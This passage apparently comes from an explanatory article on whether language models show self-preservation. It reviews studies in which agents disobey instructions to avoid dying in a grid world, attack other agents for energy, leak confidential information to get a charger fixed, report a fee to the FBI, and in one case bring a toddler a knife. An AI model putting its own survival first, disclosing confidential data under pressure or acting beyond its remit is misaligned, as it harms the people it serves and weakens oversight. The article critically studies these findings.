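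The text is poor evidence that the model valued running, because it was trying to dock on a user's instructions. The same model also broke down in a simulated business that had no battery. Andon Labs' founders recall in Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, that it had decided to shut down its vending machine business but could not stop a daily fee of two dollars. It reported the charge to the FBI as cybercrime, and its messages became increasingly existential and full of capitals. In both episodes the model failed repeatedly and had no way out, which explains the outbursts better than a fear of losing power does.

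Newer models reacted less strongly. Sharrock and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 used more capitals and emojis after each failed attempt to charge, but wrote nothing like the earlier monologue.

The episode led Sharrock and colleagues to try using a low battery to pressure models. They made models believe that the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in exchange for confidential information on a laptop screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, perhaps without recognising that the information was confidential. GPT-5 declined to share the text on the screen but gave away the laptop's location. Sharrock and colleagues don't report giving the same models the request with a full battery, so the results don't show that the threat of losing power made any difference.

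Masumori and Ikegami tested actions more directly, in a simulated grid world where language-model agents used energy at every step and died when it ran out. The instructions did not tell them to survive. In one test, the agents had to fetch treasure, and in some trials the path crossed lethal poison. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always obeyed when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time.

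Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on large amounts of text gives models survival-oriented habits. But the models that always obeyed got only about half as far through the poison as on the safe path, which suggests that the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that refused may simply have predicted that the trip would fail. A better test would use poison that killed the agent only after it had delivered the treasure, since refusing would then mean failing the task.

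In another test, two agents with little energy stood side by side with no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the instructions called the situation a game. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually shared its energy. The percentages are consistent with about six trials per condition, so they are rough. Still, such large differences between models and wordings don't suggest a single fixed drive to survive.

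Models have become much better at controlling robots since Butter-Bench. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times as fast as the fastest human team on the robot-dog tasks that people had completed in 2025. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100 across ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation trial, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. None of the ten tasks involved recharging.

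Even when a model controls a robot better, its words are not a reliable guide to its actions. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first with written questions and then with a simulated robot to control. The written answers were nearly always safe and honest. With the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Such failures were often a sign that a model had misunderstood its surroundings. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often the models would fail in everyday use. A model's written views on being switched off could be just as misleading. To find out what it would do, researchers would have to give it control of a robot with a low battery, provide a working charger and tell it to stay where it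 is.
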